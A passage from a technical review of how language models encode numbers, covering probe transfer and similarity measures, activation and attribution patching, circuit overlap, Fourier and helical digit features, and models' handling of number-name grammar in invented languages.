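A probe can fail to transfer between two formats even when they share a direction that encodes the number. Suppose digits lie at $(n, 3n)$ and words at $(n, 0)$. The direction $x$ gives the number in both formats, but the minimum-norm probe for digits is $0.1x + 0.3y$, which returns a tenth of the right answer for words. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the true values, yet $R^2$ is −2.85. Kutluozen's group found a more extreme discrepancy when they moved probes between two drawing styles. The correlation averaged 0.65, while $R^2$ fell as low as −58.8. After they rescaled the output using half of the images in the new style, $R^2$ was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The correlation is therefore worth reporting alongside $R^2$.

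### Comparing the layouts

Other measures compare the two sets of points directly. Let $X$ hold the digit activations and $Y$ the word activations, with one number per row. Procrustes disparity is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation $R$, uniform scaling $s$ and shift $t$:

$$M^2 = \min_{s,R,t} \lVert sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y \rVert^2$$

If $Y$ is first centred and scaled to a total size of 1, the result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 in both cases above, because a quarter turn maps the digits onto the words in case A and a shift does so in case B. It can therefore detect a common layout but can't distinguish a merged code from two matching ones. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that a small distance of this kind limits the average difference between what linear decoders recover from two representations. A decoder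 trained on one representation may still fail on the other, because each may need its own decoder.

Separate codes give a higher disparity. If the words in case A are in alphabetical order along the $y$ axis, from "eight" at $(0, 1)$ to "two" at $(0, 9)$, the disparity rises to 0.78.

Disparity can also be low when digits and words don't share a code. If all nine numbers were equally far from one another, a rotation could match the digits to the words in any order, including 7 to "two". Researchers check for this by shuffling the numbers and measuring again. Hu's group compared number representations across tasks and found an average disparity of about 0.010, against 0.077 to 0.273 after shuffling. A disparity of 0.1 would have been within the shuffled range, so it might not have been evidence of a shared code.

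Subspace overlap measures whether the two formats vary along the same directions. It starts from the digits' top $k$ principal components $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the directions along which the digit activations vary most, and asks how much of the words' variance they capture:

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{Var}(Yv_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

With $k = 1$, this is 0 in case A and 1 in case B. The result depends on $k$ and can change if digits and words swap roles. Ten random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 0.002 of the variance on average, so an overlap of 0.2 may be low but still far above chance. High overlap can also mislead, because both formats may vary along the same directions for reasons unrelated to number, such as the surrounding sentences.

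Canonical correlation analysis allows more flexible matching than Procrustes. It looks for one weighted sum of the digit activations and one of the word activations that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w_X, w_Y} \operatorname{corr}(Xw_X, Yw_Y)$$

It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and usually averages the results. The correlation is 1 in cases A and B and 0.47 in the alphabetical variant.

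This flexibility can mislead when a test uses few numbers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations becomes uninformative when a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are examples. Nine numbers represented in thousands of dimensions easily meet that condition. Researchers usually keep only a few principal components first, but nine points vary in at most eight directions, so keeping eight components per format can still produce perfect correlations even when the numbers are shuffled.

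Neither canonical correlation nor Procrustes disparity is very sensitive to the spacing of the number line. If the digits 1 to 9 were evenly spaced and the words for them were spaced logarithmically, the correlation would still be 0.95 and the disparity only 0.09. Psychologists found this kind of difference between Portuguese and Mundurucu number words, and a researcher who looked only at these scores could easily miss it.

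The three hypotheses predict different combinations of results:

| Test | Separate codes | Merged code | Separate subspaces, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Probe transfer | fails | works | fails |
| Procrustes disparity | near shuffled level | near 0 | near 0 |
| Subspace overlap | low | high | low |
| Canonical correlation | near shuffled level | high | high |

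The first column assumes that a probe can find the number in each format. If both formats also represent size along a line, the first canonical correlation will be high even when the rest of their layouts differ.

Real data can show signs of both separate and shared codes. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded hippocampal activity in people who chased prey in a video game. The ten main components for the player's own position captured 70.7% of the variance in the neural maps of that position, but only 12.4% of the variance in the maps of the prey's position. A decoder trained on one position still transferred to the other, and the small part that the two subspaces shared may have been enough for this.

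### From decoding to use

All of these tests can show what the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of information that is present but doesn't affect the model's choice. A model gives its first answer a score of 0 and its second a score of $Z - 2$, where $Z$ is 0 or 1. $Z$ can be worked out from the scores, but the model always chooses the first answer because $Z - 2$ is always negative. Something similar may happen with numbers. Yuchi's group could identify the larger of two numbers from the activations of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models more than 90% of the time, while the models answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time.

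Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested directly whether a model uses the direction that a probe finds. They trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama 2 7B's activations. Then they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and changed the first person's activation $a$ only along the probe's direction $u$, a vector of length 1:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + (u \cdot a_{\text{source}} - u \cdot a)\,u$$

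Here $a_{\text{source}}$ is the second person's activation. If the model uses this direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The ordinary least-squares probe was the most accurate on its training data, but the swap left the error at 13.7, the same as without a swap. With a ridge probe, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to make the swaps work.

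The formula for the probe's weight along each principal component explains the failure:

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

In this formula $n$ is the number of examples. When the variance of the activations along a component is close to zero and $\lambda = 0$, even a tiny accidental covariance produces a huge weight. The probe then points mostly in directions that have no effect on the model. A ridge penalty prevents this, but Emneby's group stress that it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the probe's direction. They chose the penalty by testing its effect on the swaps, which most probing studies don't do.

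Activation patching applies the same idea to whole activations. A researcher could run a model on "3 + 5 =", replace the activation for 3 with the one for "seven" from another run, and see whether the answer changes from 8 to 12. It should change if digits and number words share a code, but usually not if their codes are separate.

If the two formats have separate subspaces but the same layout, the result of a direct swap depends on the later layers. In case A, a layer that uses only $x$ would treat "seven" at $(0, 7)$ as 0. A layer that computes $x + y$ would treat both formats alike, so the swap would work even though the overlap is zero. If the direct swap fails, the researcher can fit a rotation from words to digits on the numbers 1 to 6, then patch in rotated versions of "seven", "eight" and "nine". Success on these held-out numbers would be good evidence for a common layout.

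Patching can also mislead. In case A, copying only the $y$ value of "seven" into the activation for 3 gives $(3, 7)$, a point that neither format ever produces. Emneby's group cite earlier work showing that such unnatural values can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

### Finding circuits by patching

Patching can also locate the parts of a model that matter for a task. de Varda and colleagues pair each problem $x$, such as 44 + 22, with a version $x'$ in which the sign is reversed, 44 − 22. For any prompt $z$, they measure how strongly the model prefers its answer to the first problem, $\hat y$, over its answer to the second, $\hat y'$:

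$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z)$$

They rescale this preference to a score $M$ that is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the reversed one. Activation patching would then run the reversed problem with one unit's activation $a_i$ copied from the original, and take the new value of $M$ as that unit's effect. This needs a separate run for every unit, which is too slow for a large model.

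Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of $M$:

$$\text{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Attribution patching measures the slope of $M$ on the reversed problem. It scores every unit with two forward runs and one backward pass, but the scores are exact only if $M$ changes linearly with the activation. For example, if $M = a_i^2$ and the activation went from 0 to 1, real patching would give an effect of 1, while attribution patching would give 0 because the slope at 0 is zero. De Varda's group therefore repeated their main test with real patching.

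The first factor in the formula makes the score zero for any unit with the same activation for 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, even if the unit represents 44. The method finds units that help the model distinguish addition from subtraction, so a circuit shared between digits and words wouldn't by itself show that the model represents 44 and "forty-four" in the same way.

### Overlap needs a floor and a ceiling

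de Varda's group define a circuit as the 1% of MLP units with the highest scores, and compare two circuits $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard overlap:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Circuit overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It should be near chance if the codes are separate and high if they are merged. Separate subspaces with the same layout could produce either result, because one unit can take input from both subspaces, as a unit that computes $x + y$ does.

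In a model with 100,000 units, each circuit has 1,000, so two random circuits would share about 10 units and contain 1,990 between them, for an overlap of about 0.005. De Varda's group report an average overlap of 0.145 for digits and English words. That is nearly 29 times the overlap expected by chance and means that the circuits share about a quarter of their units.

Even this baseline may be too low, since circuits aren't random samples of a model's units. If both circuits came from the same tenth of the units, say those in a few late layers, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.053. A fairer baseline would compare random sets that have as many units in each layer as the real circuits. de Varda's group used this kind of control for their patching test, and it would also work for overlap.

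The realistic maximum overlap is also well below 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* builds circuits from the top 5% of connections between components and finds average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of the same task. Overlap also depends on whether circuits are made of whole components or individual neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits for different tasks in Gemma 2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 when one method counted whole components. Circuits of individual neurons overlapped by at most 0.19 in any model, except those for two closely related tasks. An overlap of 0.2 could therefore be high for neurons but very low for components.

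Low overlap doesn't rule out a shared function either. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) recommends testing whether one task's circuit can do another task. For numbers, a researcher would find the circuit for digit problems, give the model word problems, and replace the activity outside that circuit with activity from a different problem. If the model still behaves normally on the word problems, the digit circuit is enough for both formats, however few parts the two circuits share. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses this test alongside overlap for symbolic and natural-language tasks, but warns that dividing by a circuit's score on its own task can exaggerate transfer when that score is very low.

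## Numbers held as strings of digits

A model with a counterpart of the visual Arabic code would represent a number by its written digits rather than its size. In such a code, 442 could be as close to 342 as 343 is, because each differs from 342 by one step in one digit. On an evenly spaced number line, 343 is a hundred times closer to 342 than 442 is. Researchers have looked for this kind of organisation in models' mistakes, in their activations and in the MLP units that produce answers.

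### Mistakes that follow the digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Amit Levy and Mor Geva give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, whose sum is 833. If a model added positions on a number line with a little noise, its wrong answers should mostly be close, such as 831 or 834. Language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, which are farther from 833 in value but have only one wrong digit.

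Levy and Geva gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. Llama 3 produces each of these answers as one token, so the pattern can't come from slips in writing one digit after another.

Levy and Geva also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was right for 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it used a magnitude code, the hundreds pairs should have been the easiest, because those numbers are the farthest apart and people find distant numbers easier to compare.

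### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva propose that the model represents each digit as a point on a circle. The digit $d$ lies at the angle

$$\theta = \frac{2\pi d}{10}$$

which is 36 degrees per step, so its coordinates are $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Each position in the number has its own circle, in its own plane of the activation space. The number 342 therefore becomes three points:

| Digit | Angle | Coordinates |
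|---|---|---|
| 3 (hundreds) | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) |
| 4 (tens) | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| 2 (units) | 72° | (0.31, 0.95) |

If each circle has radius 1, changing one digit by $k$ steps moves the number a distance of $2\sin(\pi k/10)$. Both 343 and 442 are 0.62 from 342, while 347 is 2 away because 7 is directly opposite 2 on the circle. The digits 9 and 0 are neighbours, as on the wheels of an odometer.

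To test this, Levy and Geva ran Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the numbers up to 2,000 and recorded the activation at the last token of each. For each digit position, they trained a probe that projects the activation onto two directions and reads the digit from the angle. On 200 numbers held out from training, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers.

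A flexible enough probe might recover digits even if the model doesn't represent numbers as digits, so the test was repeated with the same numbers written in other bases. Accuracy mostly stayed below 20%, though it was somewhat higher in base 5. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. The activations therefore seem to be organised around decimal digits in particular.

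Llama 3's tokenizer encodes 342 as one token, while Mistral's splits it into digits, so any similarity in how the two models represent numbers is unlikely to result simply from tokenization.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) also found a circular layout in the answers. They gave sums of two three-digit numbers to Gemma 2 2B, which also reads numbers one digit at a time, and examined the activation at the equals sign. In the last few layers, a circular probe identified the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time. A linear probe, which has to place the ten digits in order along a line, did poorly. However, a classifier with a separate direction for each digit matched the circular probe, so the accuracy alone shows that the digits are distinct but not that they form a circle. The evidence for the circle comes from plots of the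 activations' principal components.

### Turning a digit inside the model

If the model uses these circles, rotating a point should change the corresponding digit. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B problems such as 375 + 0, which it normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3, they reversed the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe. This rotates the point by half a turn, or five steps, so doing it for the tens digit of 375 should produce 325.

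The model gave exactly the intended number after 15% of edits to the hundreds digit, 10% of edits to the tens and 15% of edits to the units. About half of the answers came close, for instance with the correct digit changed but off by one. A random number would match the target 0.1% of the time, and a similar edit based on a linear probe succeeded less than 1% of the time.

So the model uses the circles, at least in part. But most edits missed their exact target, even though Levy and Geva scaled up the changed components by a constant factor to strengthen the effect. They suggest that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or that some information has already moved to later tokens by layer 3.

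### Waves that repeat along the number line

Other researchers describe the same kind of structure without starting from digits. They list the activations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and look for components that rise and fall at regular intervals. A component with period $T$ represents the number $n$ by

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

and returns to the same value after every $T$ numbers. These are called Fourier features, after the mathematical method for breaking a signal into waves.

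The period-10 feature is the circle for the units digit, since 342 and 2 have the same angle, 72 degrees. The period-100 feature is nearly the circle for the tens digit. It puts 342 at 151.2 degrees, which is the 144 degrees for the digit 4 plus 7.2 degrees for the two units. The period-100 angle changes slightly with every number, while the tens digit's angle changes only once every ten numbers. A probe may not easily distinguish the two.

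Features with periods 2 and 5 together determine a number's last digit, although neither corresponds to a digit position by itself. For 342, the period-2 feature shows that the number is even, and the period-5 feature shows that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The last digit must be 2 because no other digit meets both conditions.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of numbers up to 260. The model solved 99.7% of new problems correctly. They measured how each layer changed the scores of possible answers and found patterns that repeated with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, for instance, one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers, including the correct answer, 108. Components with long periods raised the scores of all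 numbers near 108.

They then removed one kind of component at a time:

| Removed from | Long periods | Short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% correct | 78.4% correct |
| MLP | 35.9% correct | 98.1% correct |
| Both | 5.9% correct | 27.1% correct |

Without the long periods in the MLP layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short periods in attention, it missed by less than 6. The long periods thus supply the rough size, and the short ones supply the exact digit. Even this model doesn't represent a number only as a string of digits.

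The waves come from the model's general training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, it did not develop them, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way reached only 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when it started with the number embeddings of a model trained on text.

### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a straight line. They studied the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which all represent each of these numbers as a single token. They modeled the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted sum of nine terms: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, the points would form a helix, because they would go round a circle as they moved along the line. Kantamneni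 and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalized helix.

They tested the helix in GPT-J by replacing the activation for the first number with one from another sum and measuring how much the score of that other sum's answer rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34. A reconstruction from the nine helix terms raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. So the helix contains most of the information about the number that the model needs for addition.

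A code of this kind makes addition simple in principle, because adding numbers means adding angles. For example, on the period-10 circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the period-100 circle, 7 is at 25.2 degrees and 5 is at 18, which add up to 43.2, the position of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J, they found helices for the two numbers at the start and a helix for the sum in later layers, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into the helix for the sum.

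However, principal components did better than the helix at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, so the activations probably have further structure that the model uses for these tasks.

Levy and Geva suggest that training favours circular digit codes over a plain number line because they resist noise. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 on a line, but a point that moves by 1% on a circle with ten positions is still closest to the same digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly compare the use of circles to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules. They also found signs that GPT-J would add much less accurately if it used only the linear component of its number representation.

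The number of digits also affects how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, the main component of the activations jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Cacioli found distortions at 10 and 100 in other models. The distortions also occur in Llama 3, which uses one token for each number on either side of both boundaries, so they don't require a change in the number of tokens.

### The same waves in many models

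The early work covered only a few models. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, examined the embeddings of 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They built a probe on the assumption that the embeddings follow a pattern of sine waves, and tested it on numbers left out of its training. It identified the exact number almost every time in most models and was consistently more accurate than linear, logarithmic and binary probes.

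The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely show the wave pattern. It still got 99.95% of additions right, so a model can do arithmetic well without this pattern in its embeddings. The pattern may form in later layers, or the model may use a different method.

A small experiment suggests that the pattern helps the model do arithmetic. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these numbers to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, but the rate for multiplication fell only from 8.5% to 7.7%.

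*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to later layers and ordinary text. In eight models from the same three families, the 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were identical, which wasn't true of other tokens. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. But probes trained on arithmetic prompts often failed on numbers in ordinary sentences, while probes trained on sentences worked on both. This is a reason for caution about the many results based only on arithmetic prompts.

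Matching frequencies may also be weaker evidence than they seem. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, had a stronger period-10 peak than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could identify a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings, while it did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

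A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the embedding of a number is its last digit plus $B$ times the number formed by the other digits. If $B$ is 0.001, 342 lies at 2.034, and all numbers below 1,000 that end in 2 lie between 2 and 2.1. If $B$ is 1, 342 lies at 36, and so do 351 and 360. The average difference between numbers with different last digits is the same in both cases, and so is the period-10 peak. But in the second case, variation in the other digits hides the last one.

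This weakens the argument from matching frequencies, but not the evidence from probes that recovered the exact values of unseen numbers. Fu and colleagues also report that models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters passed the stricter test almost perfectly for periods 2, 5 and 10. Their other experiments link these periods to the use of base 10. When they trained small transformers on addition in base 15, the embeddings instead separated numbers by their remainder when divided by 3, 5 and 15.

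### Separate units for hundreds, tens and units

A model could represent digits separately and still calculate with the whole number at once. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, therefore looked for MLP units that handle a single digit position in three-digit additions and subtractions without carrying. For each position, they selected units that responded similarly when that part of the problem was the same, such as 7 + 1 in the last place, and differently when it changed.

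They then swapped activations between problems. In one example, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, and the units-digit group receives its activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. This is how often the answer changed in exactly the intended way for addition:

| Model | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.5% | 33% | 51% |
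| Llama 3 70B | 33.5% | 15% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.5% | 54% | 44% |

All three models read and write each of these numbers as a single token, so the separation of digits by position must come from training. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.2% to 45.8%, and no other combination of old and new digits gained more than about 5 percentage points. Swapping the units group was less precise and sometimes changed the tens digit too.

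Together, these groups include about 60% of the MLP units per layer in the part of Llama 3 8B that Baeumel and colleagues searched. The percentages come from the selection threshold that worked best for each group, which may make the groups look more effective than a threshold fixed in advance would. The results are good evidence that the model can change one digit without the others, but not that it has three small, self-contained circuits.

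Carrying seems to depend on something else. When the swapped units came from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model's answer to 347 + 231 tended to change to 572 rather than 582, so the swap transferred the last digit but not the carried ten.

Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, looked different. Just before writing the first digit of the answer, it had a very large group for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that soon faded, and none for the units. It probably works out the later digits only when it needs them, as a person adding from left to right might look one column ahead for a carry.

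### How close this comes to the Arabic code

These codes follow place value, which is the most important property of Dehaene's visual Arabic code. They can also support parity judgments, one of that code's functions. Fu and colleagues used linear probes on their transformer's embeddings to distinguish odd from even numbers almost perfectly, even though each number was a single token.

But these codes aren't visual. A text-only model receives no information about the shapes of digits, so the resemblance between 3 and 8 should not lead it to confuse them. A string of digits also requires only ten distinct symbols, which need no order among themselves, whereas the circles put 3 between 2 and 4. This order matters for arithmetic but not for recognising numerals. The helix also combines digit-like features in the same activation with a linear component that follows the number's size, and the triple-code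 model would assign size to a separate code.

It is also unclear whether the code is specific to digits. Zhou, Kantamneni, Kadlčík, Baeumel and their colleagues worked only with numbers written in digits. Štefánik and colleagues fit probes to the words "one" to "ten", and in some models the probes identified 8 of the 10 words when each was left out of training in turn. However, they didn't test whether probes trained on digits work on words.

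In an appendix, Levy and Geva tested their digit probes for Llama 3 8B on the words "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked at 68.6%, at layer 14. A code used only for digits should have given a much lower score, though only part of the code may carry over to words.

Llama 3.1 8B also uses base-10 features on problems that contain no digits. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested it on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114.

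Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for the periodic features on sums written in digits, then used them to change the hidden total in the month questions. The answers shifted to the month that matched the new total, although the changes had to be ten times the features' normal size. They made these edits at layer 18, where the model has already combined the two inputs. The results show that a sum from a worded question can end up in the same base-10 code as a sum in digits, but not how the model first represents the word "six".

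## Numbers held as words

In people, the verbal code consists of words they can say and hear. A text-only model has no speech, and it receives digits as text too, so a verbal code in a model would have to mean something else. The model might have activations that occur only with spelled-out numbers, represent the grammar of number names, or store arithmetic facts as sequences of words, so that "seven times eight" leads directly to "fifty-six". A model could have any of these without the others.

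### Activations for spelled-out numbers

In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) gave 100 short calculations, written both in symbols (such as "3\*1-2=?") and in English and Chinese words, to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, a linear classifier could tell the two formats apart without error. It used only the activation at the last token, which was nearly always a question mark, so the information about format must have come from earlier tokens.

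This shows that spelled-out calculations produce distinctive activations, but not that the model has a separate code for number words. A fixed shift that marks the format would be enough to produce this result. The classifier may not have relied on the numbers, because the operators also differ ("times" instead of \*).

Another classifier separated the calculations, in both formats, from ordinary language and from questions such as "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" It was also perfectly accurate at every layer after the embedding layer. But when Kisako and colleagues applied it to school maths problems told as stories, it grouped them with ordinary language at every layer. The classifier seems to have learned to recognise a type of text rather than to detect whether the model had to calculate.

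### How languages build number names

In English, "three hundred forty-two" means 3 × 100 + 40 + 2. The phrase has no word for the multiplication or the addition, and only word order distinguishes "two hundred" (2 × 100) from "hundred two" (100 + 2).

Other languages combine numbers differently. German puts the unit before the ten, so 42 is zweiundvierzig, or 2 + 40. French builds 80 as quatre-vingts (4 × 20) and 97 as quatre-vingt-dix-sept (4 × 20 + 10 + 7). Bengali forms 29 by subtraction, as 30 − 1, and Birom, a language of Nigeria, forms it as 2 × 12 + 5. Languages also differ in how visible the parts are. Japanese writes 30 as "three ten", while English "thirty" partly hides the three.

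Such rules save memory. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) points out that someone who knows the words for units and tens can work out the numbers in between.

Johnson, Mak and colleagues made an early attempt to find this knowledge in transformers in *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2020). They trained probes on BERT, DistilBERT and XLM, using number names up to 1,000 in English, Japanese, Danish and French. The probes could usually tell a valid name from an invalid one, such as "two hundred three and fifty", but mostly did poorly at telling which of two names stood for the larger number. The researchers had loosely expected Japanese to be the easiest language and French the hardest, but the results did not follow that order. They made the invalid names by joining random pieces of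 valid ones, so a probe might have succeeded by spotting odd word pairs. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

The task is now easy for familiar names in English. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, five open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters scored at least 99.6% at spelling out expressions such as 2 \* 12 + 3, though they solved far fewer of the same expressions when these were in words. However, the score covers only the first token of the answer, and the first number was never above 20, so a model could pass by knowing the words for 0 to 20 without combining any. Unfamiliar number systems are a better test of the grammar of number names.

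### Puzzles about unfamiliar number systems

High-school students solve puzzles about such systems at linguistics olympiads. They get some number names from an unfamiliar language, with their values, and have to work out how the names are built. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) adapted ten of these puzzles, each from a different language, with bases from 5 to 24. They tested two reasoning models on the puzzles, OpenAI's o1-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

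To keep the models from recognising a language, they replaced its words with single letters or made-up words. One puzzle comes from Drehu, a language spoken near New Caledonia that counts in twenties. It includes the line

masaad pagig nge masaad opbob = 31

where masaad is 1, pagig is 20 and opbob is 10, so the name means 1 × 20 + 1 + 10. In another version of the puzzle, the operations are explicit:

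(masaad × pagig) + masaad + opbob = 31

Further versions use an unfamiliar symbol or a made-up word for each operation, such as "xebrut" for plus.

Each model tried every version five times. Both did significantly better with the familiar symbols than with the operations left implicit, and o1-mini solved essentially all the puzzles that used them. Unfamiliar operators didn't reliably help. In the puzzles with made-up words, they didn't help DeepSeek and made o1-mini worse. The Drehu puzzle kept its brackets in these versions, so showing how the words grouped wasn't enough. People also find these puzzles harder when an unfamiliar word marks the operation, probably because they first have to work out which words are numbers.

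Bhattacharya and colleagues then checked whether some other feature of the number systems caused the failures. They wrote pairs of simple puzzles that differed in one respect, such as the order of the parts or whether 27 was expressed as 20 + 7 or 30 − 3. In a typical puzzle, A B = 51, A C = 57 and D B = 41, and the model had to find D C, which is 47. GPT-4 and o1-mini solved every type, while GPT-3.5 failed on subtraction and on unusual bases. In a larger test with 15 bases from 4 to 19, each with two sets of symbols, GPT-3.5 solved 14 of the 30 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 28, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all 30.

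When the operations were implicit, o1-mini did better if the prompt named the language or its base. A general explanation that number names can hide addition and multiplication helped less. When the operations were explicit, information about the language or base tended to make its answers worse.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the models can't infer the hidden structure of number names as people can. The contrast between familiar symbols and no symbols is good evidence that much of the models' difficulty came from implicit operations. But the simple puzzles don't rule out that the models also struggle to combine several features at once, which the olympiad puzzles require. There were only ten olympiad puzzles, and no people attempted the versions with made-up words.

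### Six invented languages

A newer experiment gives a different picture. In 2022 the computational linguist Richard Sproat had used the reading of numbers as an example of a boring problem that neural networks still couldn't solve reliably. A network might read 1,234,567 correctly until the end and then finish with "five hundred seventy six". Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, returned to the problem with six languages they had invented, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. This is how the languages express 2,022:

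| Language | Name | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Neoferulian | kei kero kei fotik sei | 2 × 1000 + 2 × 10 + 2 |
| Ferulian | kei kero keifti sei | 2 × 1000 + 20 + 2 |
| Archiferulian | kei kero keifti ssei | the same, with a sound change |
| Continental Ferulian | kei kero sei pa keifti | 2 × 1000 + 2 + 20 |
| Lurefian | kero kei keifti sei | 1000 × 2 + 20 + 2 |
| Archilurefian | kero kei sei pa keifti | 1000 × 2 + 2 + 20 |

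Neoferulian needs only 12 basic words for all the numbers up to 999,999. Continental Ferulian puts units before tens, like German, and Lurefian puts the multiplier after "thousand", like Igbo.

For most of the languages, the models saw fewer than 50 examples, including all the numbers from 1 to 30 and a few large ones. They then had to name 500 other numbers, either by reasoning about the rules or by writing a program to apply them. The programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, got almost no names completely right, and its reasoning failed on three of the six languages.

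Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages. Its errors in Lurefian and Archilurefian came from a bug in the answer key. In these languages, only the multiplier "one" was supposed to come before "thousand", but the key also put every other multiplier that began with the digit 1, such as 163, before it. Opus 4.8 put 163 after "thousand", as the intended rule requires. Li and Sproat therefore count its performance as perfect.

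This overturns the broad claim that language models can't infer the implicit structure of number names. It doesn't show that Opus 4.8 could solve the olympiad puzzles, which are harder in some ways. All six invented languages use base 10, and the examples give the basic words on their own. An olympiad solver may have to extract those words from a few complex names in base 6 or 20. Still, the earlier failures now look more like limits of particular models than of transformers in general.

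People need far less data to learn number names. Li and Sproat note that many children learn to count from one language alone, while Claude's training presumably included trillions of tokens in many languages, along with descriptions of how number names work. Claude's success also doesn't show how it represents the names internally, since a model that writes a program to name numbers doesn't need to hold each number as a sequence of words.

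### How far people store multiplication in words

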